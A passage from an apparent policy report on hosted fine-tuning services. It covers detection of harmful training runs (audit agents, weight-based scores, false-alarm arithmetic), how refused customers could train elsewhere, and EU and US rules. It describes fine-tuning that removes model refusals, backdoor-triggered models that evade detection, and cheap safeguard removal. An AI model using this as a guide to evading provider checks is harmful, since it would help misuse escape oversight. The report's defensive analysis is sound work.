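All four have to hold. Even a perfect detector achieves little if a refused customer can finish the same run elsewhere that afternoon.

### How much training passes through a few providers

The hosted market is small enough that its main companies could agree on common checks. Apart from OpenAI, which is leaving the market, six companies provide most of the services described so far. There appear to be no public figures for the share of reward training these companies handle, and a good deal clearly happens elsewhere. Model developers and companies such as Cursor and Cognition train on their own clusters, and a hobbyist can train a small model on a single GPU.

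The share of harmful training that happens on hosted services also depends on the harm. Someone who wants a small model to write fraudulent emails does not need a hosted service. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes dozens of GPUs and people who can run them, so outsiders who attempt it are more likely to use a hosted service.

### Telling harmful runs from harmless ones

Some kinds of training are easy to recognise, such as agent runs on Tinker, whose records include tool output with an advantage of 0. A simple program could probably find most such runs, so a provider could enforce a ban on all agent training fairly well on its own machines. A harmful purpose is much harder to recognise. A run that teaches a model to find security holes may look the same whether the customer wants to repair them or exploit them.

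Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested whether a language model could do this investigation. (Schulman co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, mentioned earlier.) They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the training data, the original model and the trained model, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. The auditor could read individual examples, have another model summarise the whole file, ask both models the same question, and run Python code. It could also test a model on 330 harmful requests and adapt them to whatever it had noticed in the data.

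Published tests have found that a provider's screening of fine-tuning can fail, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues that filtering the data alone is not enough. Egler and colleagues therefore audited five harmless models and eight harmful ones that had passed OpenAI's existing checks, running 20 audits on each model.

| What the auditor could do | Harmful models caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
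|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Use the full set of tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Run ten audits with data and questions, then have another agent review them | 49.4% | 50.7% |

An auditor that could only question the models caught almost nothing. A training provider also has the training data, which gives it an advantage over anyone who sees only the finished model.

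The 56.2% figure depends on accepting one false alarm in 100 audits. With the threshold raised enough to avoid that alarm, the same auditor caught only 6.2%. One alarm in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from almost zero to about 5%, and the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests because the 100 audits covered only five models. Egler and colleagues chose the threshold using the same audits they report, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new models. But they deliberately included difficult harmless cases, so ordinary customers might cause fewer false alarms. A newer auditor would probably also do better than Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

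Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One model, trained on the Kashmiri language for a harmless purpose, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful or coherent. Even well-meant training can weaken a model's safeguards. A provider therefore has to decide whether it is looking for bad intentions or for unsafe models, because the Kashmiri project had no bad intent but might still count as unsafe.

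All 13 models came from supervised training. *Token Buncher* (2025) notes that studies of harmful fine-tuning usually assume this method. In reward training, the customer supplies no file of finished answers, but the provider could show the auditor the prompts, the sampled answers and their advantages. The answers with the highest advantages would be a sensible place to start. No one has yet shown that an auditor would do as well with this material.

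Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, take a different approach, which needs neither the training data nor the model's answers. They look only at how training changed the weights. First they train reference models on purely harmful, purely refusing and purely ordinary examples. Let μ_H be the average weight change in the harmful references and μ_N the average in the others. The method then describes the change in an unknown model, ΔW, as a mixture of the two:

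ΔW ≈ a · μ_H + b · μ_N, with a and b not below zero

score = a / (a + b)

For example, if the best fit is a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score measures resemblance to the harmful references, not the share of harmful examples in the data.

Bao and colleagues report the chance that their method scores a randomly chosen harmful model higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average was between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the test. It was 0.995 even when only 5% of the training examples were harmful. The chance was 0.23, worse than guessing, for models that behaved harmfully only when a particular trigger appeared. It rose to 0.72 after the researchers added references for that type of training.

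This method would suit a hosted provider, which already has both the base model and the trained adapter. Four to eight reference runs of each kind were enough for each base model. The method intrudes less on customers because nobody has to read their data. But a provider must choose a score above which to act, and these figures do not show how many harmless customers would exceed it. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised training, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and left reinforcement learning to future work.

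*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests an audit for models whose training data someone has secretly tampered with. The audit correctly named the affected task for 56 of 108 tampered models and flagged about 3% of clean ones. One false alarm came from a model trained to turn structured data into sentences. It used the word "record" in nearly every answer, which the original model never did. Specialised training is supposed to change a model's behaviour, so a check that looks for unusual changes will tend to flag legitimate specialised models.

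### Why a good check produces mostly false alarms

Suppose customers start 100,000 training runs and 10 of them are harmful. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published the real ones. A check that catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 9 of the 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless runs. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged runs would be harmful.

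In general, if h is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged runs that are harmful is

h · d / (h · d + (1 − h) · f)

With h = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, about 0.9% of flagged runs are harmful. Better detection hardly helps, because in 100,000 runs, a check that caught all 10 harmful ones would still flag about 1,000 harmless ones. For half of the flagged runs to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that a check was that accurate, a study would need about 33,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms. A study of 100 such runs with no false alarms would not rule out a rate of about 3%, or 3,000 false alarms in this example.

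False alarms would affect frequent customers most. If false alarms were independent, a researcher who started 50 harmless runs would have about a 39% chance of triggering at least one. A provider that suspended accounts automatically would soon lose many of its best customers.

A second, costlier review of the flagged runs could make the numbers manageable. How much it helps depends on whether it repeats the first check's mistakes:

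| Stage | Runs examined | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 100,000 | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Second review, if its errors are unrelated to the first check's | about 1,009 | about 8 | about 10 |
| Second review, if it wrongly confirms a fifth of the false alarms | about 1,009 | about 8 | about 200 |

The second review in this table also catches 90% of the harmful runs it examines, but it cannot catch the one that the first check missed.

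Repeating the same check may not help much. When *Localize-and-Detect* audited 30 clean models three times with freshly generated answers, it wrongly flagged the same one each time. For a useful second review, staff could gather new evidence by looking at the account's other runs, asking the customer what the project is for, or having a specialist test the model. At two hours per flagged run, this would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

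Egler and colleagues offer some evidence that a second look can help. Their reviewing agent read the conclusions of ten separate audits and could consult the full records and investigate further before giving its own score. It caught 49.4% of harmful models without a false alarm, while a single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%. The test was small, and the agent examined every model rather than only those flagged by an earlier check.

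Automated audits would be affordable for most runs. The simple audit that caught 20.3% at a 1% false-alarm rate involved reading the data and questioning both models. Running it once took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job in the study cost $120. The full set of tools costs more. Ten audits and a review would cost at least $10, about a sixth of the cost of the $61 Tinker run. A provider could afford this for runs that a cheap check had already flagged, but it would be a heavy surcharge on a $5 experiment.

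### Acting before the weights leave

A provider that keeps the weights, as OpenAI did, can act at any time. Tinker customers can download their checkpoints, so Thinking Machines Lab would have to finish its check before the download. A delay of a few minutes would hardly matter after a run of several hours. A staff review could take days, though, and a company waiting to release a product would object.

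Even if the provider withholds the download, the customer can still query the model through `sample` while training continues. But the model's answers are generated on the provider's machines, so the provider can examine them and end the run.

A provider that keeps the model can also monitor requests to it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as it processes a request. The classifier detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy and low to moderate false-alarm rates, but the study covered only one family of attacks.

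A provider could make harmful examples less effective instead of refusing a run. *Antibody* (2026) first prepares the base model to resist harmful training, then gives suspected harmful examples less weight in each update. It reports that this protects the model while improving its performance on the customer's task. The method requires the provider to control the training algorithm, as in a grader-based service. But on Tinker, the customer chooses the loss and the advantages. If the provider secretly changed their effect, researchers could no longer trust the results of legitimate experiments.

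### Where a refused customer could go

A refused customer loses access to the provider's machines, and perhaps a checkpoint, but keeps the training script, prompts and grader. Moving to a rival can be easy, since Baseten's service runs existing Tinker scripts with a compatibility package. Refusals would have little effect unless providers applied similar standards or shared the names of customers they had refused.

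Open software lets users train models without a training provider. SkyRL released its first open server for Tinker's calls on 6 October 2025, five days after Tinker's launch. In retrain, the user switches between Tinker and local GPUs by changing the settings, and a single local GPU can handle both sampling and training. *Tutorial* explains how to run SkyRL's server on machines rented from Google. A company that rents out GPUs may know who its customer is but does not normally see the prompts and advantages.

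How much a refusal matters then depends on the model's size. The table assumes, as before, a price of $3 per GPU hour and, for the largest model, separate groups of GPUs for sampling and training.

| Model | GPUs needed | Rent per hour | Who could train it without a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 | $3 | A programmer with some patience |
| 30 billion, mixture-of-experts | 8 | $24 | A programmer who can manage a multi-GPU machine |
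| About 1 trillion, mixture-of-experts | About 64 | $192 | A team with experience of distributed training |

The middle row comes from Moritz and Griggs, two SkyRL developers, who give the commands for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight GPUs. Their example uses the smallest possible adapter, and a larger one would need more memory.

At the top end, Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token, according to Thinking Machines Lab. It is about as large as Kimi-K2.6, so the earlier estimate of 64 GPUs applies to it too. A small group refused access to Tinker would therefore have to set up and operate such a cluster itself, which is a much bigger obstacle than the price of a run. But renting 64 GPUs for ten hours costs $1,920, which would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group with capable engineers.

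A customer who is refused access to one large model could also turn to another. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, puts Inkling in the same general size class as the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2. Some customers could use a much smaller model. In the robot experiments described earlier, a trained 4-billion-parameter model beat an untrained 27-billion-parameter one. But Makora's small models could not learn to write good GPU programs, so hosted services may matter most for harmful tasks that only a very large model can learn.

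A refused customer has no direct substitute when the developer offers a model for training but never releases its weights. Nobody can train that model elsewhere without stealing the weights, and even a downloaded adapter is useless without the base model it modifies.

### Thinking Machines Lab's own position

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in summer 2026, gives hosted training this role. The company regards safe open models as public goods because they let many people inspect and change how AI behaves. It also accepts that release is irreversible and that indiscriminate release is unsafe. As an example of the danger, it cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security holes and wrote working programs to exploit them.

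The company would widen access in stages, beginning with a limited group who can only send requests to the model. Hosted fine-tuning could come between this and full release, letting customers train the model with their own data, loss functions and training loops while the provider monitored use and could withdraw access. The company acknowledges that this allows more misuse than ordinary requests do, but considers it less risky than releasing the weights. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and a model might never reach full release.

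Before releasing Inkling, the company ran its own tests for dangerous abilities and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's tendency to refuse. These versions were no better than existing open models at dangerous biological, chemical or cyber tasks. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

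This conclusion depends on comparing Inkling with models anyone could already download. If every developer used only that comparison, each could release a model slightly stronger than the last, and no single step would look dangerous. Thinking Machines Lab calls the comparison important but not sufficient, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The company released Inkling's weights on the same day it offered the model for training on Tinker. There was therefore no initial period when the general public could train Inkling only under monitoring, and anyone blocked on Tinker can train it elsewhere. The staged approach matters more for future models. The company calls its framework high-level rather than a complete release standard, and has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next or what would stop a release.

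It also hopes to make models safer to release by leaving specialised dangerous knowledge out of their training data. Early research suggests that this can reduce harmful abilities without damaging unrelated ones, but a capable model might infer what was left out. If this approach worked, safety would depend less on catching harmful retraining later.

### The case for provider checks

Checks can be worthwhile even if they catch only some harmful runs. A malicious customer does not know which runs a provider will catch, and has more to lose if the provider has verified their identity. If investigators later find a harmful adapter in circulation, the provider may also be able to use its records to match the adapter to a saved checkpoint and an account. The detection studies above do not measure deterrence, but a person who lacks the skill to run a cluster has reason to fear losing access to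 a hosted service.

Identity checks can also make detection more useful. Suppose that verified organisations account for 90,000 of the 100,000 runs but only 2 of the 10 harmful ones. If the provider examines only the other 10,000 runs, the same detection check finds about 7 harmful ones and wrongly flags 100. About one alarm in 15 is then real, compared with one in 112 when the provider examines every run. However, the provider misses any harmful run by a verified customer, and customers without an established organisation come under more suspicion.

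Providers also have their own reasons to check. *Surgery* (2026) argues that a provider that trains a model on a customer's data and then hosts it is entirely responsible for its safety, and may face legal liability if the model does harm. Providers that let customers download the weights may feel less of this pressure.

The case for strict access is strongest for the largest models, where a hosted service saves an attacker the most work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to openness instead of a choice between open and closed. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* likewise recommends stricter conditions for more advanced systems, and suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. A provider could apply the same principle to training. A student with a small model would need only an ordinary account, while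 a customer who wanted to retrain the strongest model would have to prove their identity and explain the project. This would work best before the weights became public, because verification can hardly restrict a model anyone can download.

### The case against

The most serious objection to policing is that harmful customers who are caught may train elsewhere. If a provider catches 9 harmful customers and 6 of them finish their training elsewhere, it has prevented 3 harmful runs after investigating about 1,000 harmless customers. The 6 who leave may also become harder to find, because they train on machines where nobody monitors the content. Strict checks could also drive away legitimate customers, which would reduce the share of training that any careful provider sees. The objection is strongest for small open-weight models, where moving is easy.

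A second review would also add to the loss of privacy described in the previous section, because staff would have to look into about 1,000 harmless runs. Automated checks on the weights could spare many customers this review, if they worked well enough for reward training.

Checks also give private companies power over what people may do with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents the case for open models, which is that only they can truly belong to the user, while access to a company's model depends on the company's rules. It also acknowledges that open weights make gatekeeping impossible. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject having to choose between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate oversight. They want safety measures that leave room for decentralised innovation.

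An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues against restriction on security grounds, though it accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models let many teams look for weaknesses. A provider that refused all training on attack techniques could also block people who build tools to detect those techniques.

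Safety researchers would have the same problem, because some of their work requires training harmful models. Egler and colleagues had to make eight to test their auditor. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites studies of whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them and how much harm a motivated attacker could do with a released model. A good detector should flag many of these projects.

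A provider can make exceptions for researchers it approves, but then it decides who may study its own models and can also influence what they publish. Under Thinking Machines Lab's grant terms, recipients must get the company's written approval before they publish work that uses its materials or mentions it. The rule covers only grant recipients, and the company encourages publication and claims no ownership of the results. Still, a researcher who used a grant to find a serious weakness in Inkling would need the company's permission to publish it.

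## What do existing and proposed rules ask of providers?

The checks described so far are mostly voluntary. Whether the law requires more depends on which of three roles a company has. The developer trains the base model, the customer modifies it, and the machine provider supplies the computing power. When Copernicus trains a Qwen model on Tinker, Alibaba is the developer and Thinking Machines Lab is the machine provider. When Copernicus trains Inkling there, Thinking Machines Lab has both roles. If Copernicus trains Inkling on rented GPUs instead, a cloud company is the machine provider.

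The laws already passed mainly address developers. Two American measures would address machine providers, but neither was law when last reported.

| Rule | Status | Main role it addresses | Does it cover a hosted training service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developer | Yes for models it develops itself; otherwise only in unusual cases |
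| California's and New York's frontier-AI laws | Enacted | Developer | Probably only if it develops a very large model |
| US customer-identification rule | Proposed in January 2024 | Machine provider | Unclear, and only for foreign customers |
| US Remote Access Security Act | Before the Senate in July 2026 | Machine provider | Possibly, and only for foreign customers |

### The European Union's rules for models

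The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that only supplies the machines is not a provider. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for models, confirms in its FAQ that they apply only to providers.

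A model's legal provider must document how it built the model, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

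The Act does not specify when a customer who fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the legal provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the customer becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

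If a customer can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

### The threshold for Inkling

The guidelines include a common formula for the computation that training takes:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, and the model uses 41 billion parameters for each token. The estimate for the original training is

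6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A third of this is about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The 100-step run priced earlier trains on 64 million tokens. With Inkling, it would take

6 × 41 billion × 64 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about four millionths of the threshold, so Copernicus could repeat the run more than 230,000 times before becoming the provider of a new model. At the Tinker price for Kimi-K2.6, a model of similar size, those runs would cost about $145 million.

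These figures are estimates. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and defines P as the total number of parameters. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters in total, so the estimate counts only those it uses. This fits the Commission's more general method, which counts the operations in each pass through the model. The choice does not affect the comparison, because P is the same in both calculations and cancels out:

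share of the threshold = 3 × 64 million / 45 trillion ≈ 0.000004

Reinforcement fine-tuning also uses computation to generate answers. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, even if the developer later discards some of the data. If these answers count as such data, the share rises to about six millionths.

The estimate also puts Inkling slightly above 10²⁵ operations, so Thinking Machines Lab may have the stricter duties as its developer, even though it released the weights. The company could contest this by showing that Inkling does not match the most advanced models, and it has already written that Inkling is not the strongest model available.

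### Who is responsible for a small modification

It is not always clear who has modified a model on a hosted service. When customers fine-tune through a company's interface, the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor. OpenAI kept the weights of every customer's version of o4-mini, so OpenAI could count as having modified the model. The Commission would then treat each version as part of OpenAI's model, and OpenAI's duties would cover it. A Tinker customer writes the training loop and can download the result, which suggests that the customer is responsible. The Commission assesses each case individually and may also look at the contract. If it follows this reasoning, a service that keeps more control over its customers' models will have more legal duties.

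A customer whose modification falls below the threshold normally has no duties under the rules for models. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that a developer cannot foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that developers should consider smaller modifications in their own risk assessments. Thinking Machines Lab did something similar when it trained harmful versions of Inkling before release.

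The one-third figure is only an indication. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, reads the guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment, with a presumption of significant change above one-third. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, says that customers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. If a customer used a short run, far below the threshold, to remove Inkling's refusals, a regulator could still argue that the run significantly changed the systemic risk. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

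The Act also has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products that contain a model. These rules depend on what the system does, not on how much training the model had. For example, they prohibit certain kinds of harmful manipulation and set stricter requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Act has no separate category for agents, so turning the ticket sorter into an agent that issues refunds would not by itself trigger a new set of rules.

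### Customer identification in the United States

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that the rule would also apply to foreign resellers of American cloud services. Cloud companies would also have to report certain transactions in which foreign customers train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

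The Department of Commerce had not finalised its proposed rule by March 2025, the date of the copy used for the AGORA AI policy database's entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders on which the department based the proposal. The rule imposes no duties unless the department has finalised it since.

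Even a final rule might not cover Tinker. The proposal concerns infrastructure as a service, which usually means basic computing resources on which customers run their own software. Tinker customers run the script on their own computer and can send only a fixed set of calls to the GPUs, so Thinking Machines Lab could argue that it sells training, not infrastructure. A cloud company that rented GPUs to hosted services would have to identify only the foreign ones, and it might not know who any service's customers were.

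In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition argued for a lighter duty, under which cloud companies could rely on customers' own statements about their AI models when deciding what to report. This is reasonable for a company that rents out GPUs and cannot see what runs on them. A hosted training service has less need for such statements because it already knows the model, the number of tokens and the kind of training.

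### Export controls on remote access

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can often use the same chips over the internet, which American export rules do not generally control. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate this access. The Senate had not yet voted on the bill when Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) on 30 July. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, but Freshfields saw a meaningful chance that this one would pass, possibly as part of a larger defence bill.

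The bill would restrict nothing until BIS decided which chips, countries and uses to cover. Freshfields describes remote access in the bill as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item that is physically somewhere else. A Tinker customer abroad arguably does this with every training call. But *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, criticises the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A service that sells training calls might therefore fall outside that definition.

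If BIS used the new power against Chinese companies and the final text covered hosted training, Thinking Machines Lab would probably have to turn away customers its current contract allows. It would have to find out who its customers were and where they were, but not what they trained, so an American customer with a harmful purpose would be unaffected.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act also covers developers of very large models. Neither appears to give a company duties merely because training runs on its machines. By the estimate above, Inkling's original training used about a ninth as many operations as the California threshold, so Thinking Machines Lab would probably not be covered as its developer either.

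California's definition of a frontier model counts later fine-tuning together with the original training. It is unclear whether a customer who briefly retrains another company's open-weight frontier model would count as the developer of a frontier model.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says thresholds are attractive because they can spare small companies from duties they could not afford. It also acknowledges that most risks increase gradually, while a threshold draws a sharp line between companies.

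### Proposals for checks by compute providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes rules for cloud companies modeled on those for banks. American banks must verify their customers' identities, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Cloud companies would do the same for customers who use about as much computation as GPT-4's training, which cost an estimated $50 million.

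Such a customer would have to name its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, and explain in general terms why it needs the computing power. The cloud company would check these details against government registers and keep records. It would report customers who match a high-risk profile, for instance those on an export blacklist or whose source of money is unclear. The government could also require the company to refuse service.

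Egan and Heim designed the scheme to protect privacy. Cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip, so they can calculate how much computation a customer has used without looking at the customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Heim co-wrote, considers whether cloud companies could also classify workloads, for instance as training or ordinary use of a model.

Both tasks are easier for a hosted training service. It counts tokens for billing and knows the size of the model, so it can apply the formula above to every account. Hours of GPU time would not show what each customer used, because one GPU may work for several customers at once. The service also knows which calls are for training. A cloud company that rents GPUs to the service sees only one very large customer. Egan and Heim propose that the cloud company ask, where relevant, about anyone who sublets the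 computing power, but only the hosted service could measure each user's share.

Customers may try to stay below a threshold by splitting their work. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, some people divided larger sums between days or accounts. Egan and Heim expect developers to split large training runs in the same way and suggest that cloud companies share information to detect it, although antitrust law may restrict this. Reporting rules also need enforcement, since few banks complied with them before 1985, when the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty.

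### Why compute thresholds miss fine-tuning

A fine-tuning customer does not need to split the computation, because the developer has already done most of it and the customer adds very little. The table compares several thresholds with the 100-step Inkling run.

| Threshold | Operations | Equivalent number of Inkling runs |
|---|---|---|
| Large models under Executive Order 14110, since revoked | 10²⁶ | 6.4 million |
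| Presumed systemic risk in the EU | 10²⁵ | 640,000 |
| Customer becomes the legal provider of a modified Inkling | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 230,000 |
| Proposed international limit on post-training | 10²³ | 6,400 |

The last row comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set thresholds for computation, and only one of these gives a figure for post-training, the training that follows a model's original run. That proposal would ban post-training above 10²³ operations, but thousands of runs like this one would together fall below that limit.

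The same proposal would require licensing or monitoring for computing clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, a common AI chip. This would cover hosted services and anyone who used 64 H100s to train a trillion-parameter model. Someone training an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU would fall below the limit.

A threshold lowered enough to catch a single run would cover almost everyone who trains models seriously, including many students. The Commission's guidelines give an H100's top speed as 989 trillion operations per second and assume that it achieves half of this in practice. At that rate, one H100 could do the Inkling run's computation in about nine hours.

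*Small models, big threats* (2026) also concludes that limits on computation strict enough to prevent harmful uses of small models would disrupt ordinary work, such as transcribing calls and detecting spam. The computation needed for a single biomedical research experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computation, and leave those models to other safeguards.

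Small training runs can also be dangerous. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. The model is old and the experiment used supervised rather than reinforcement training, but no plausible compute threshold would have covered a run that small.

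### Rules based on capability or identity

A rule could depend on what the trained model can do instead of how much computation the training took. Lawmakers would have to define the dangerous abilities, choose the tests and decide who must run them. On Tinker, every checkpoint would need its own test, so a 100-step run that saves a checkpoint every 20 steps would need five. The results may depend on the tools and instructions that the testers give the model, especially if it is an agent.

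Testing only the base model would be cheaper. The law could then require stricter checks for any training of a model above a certain level of ability, however short the run. This would catch the removal of safeguards from a very capable model, but it would also burden everyone who trained that model for a harmless purpose.

The AI Act already contains part of such a rule. The Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ operations, and it can base that decision on the model's autonomy and use of tools. But it has to designate each model individually, which is practical for a few base models and hardly so for thousands of adapters trained by customers.

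A rule based on identity would not depend on the length of the run either. A hosted service would have to verify customers before their first run on any model the rule covers and keep records linking each person or company to its checkpoints. The government would have to specify whom the service must refuse.

Egan and Heim's proposal would keep costs down by requiring checks on only the few customers who use the most computation. A rule that didn't exempt smaller users might require the same paperwork for a student's $5 experiment as for a large company's project, unless it covered only the most capable models. The rule would also have to apply to companies that rent out GPUs, or customers who failed the check could use those companies instead.
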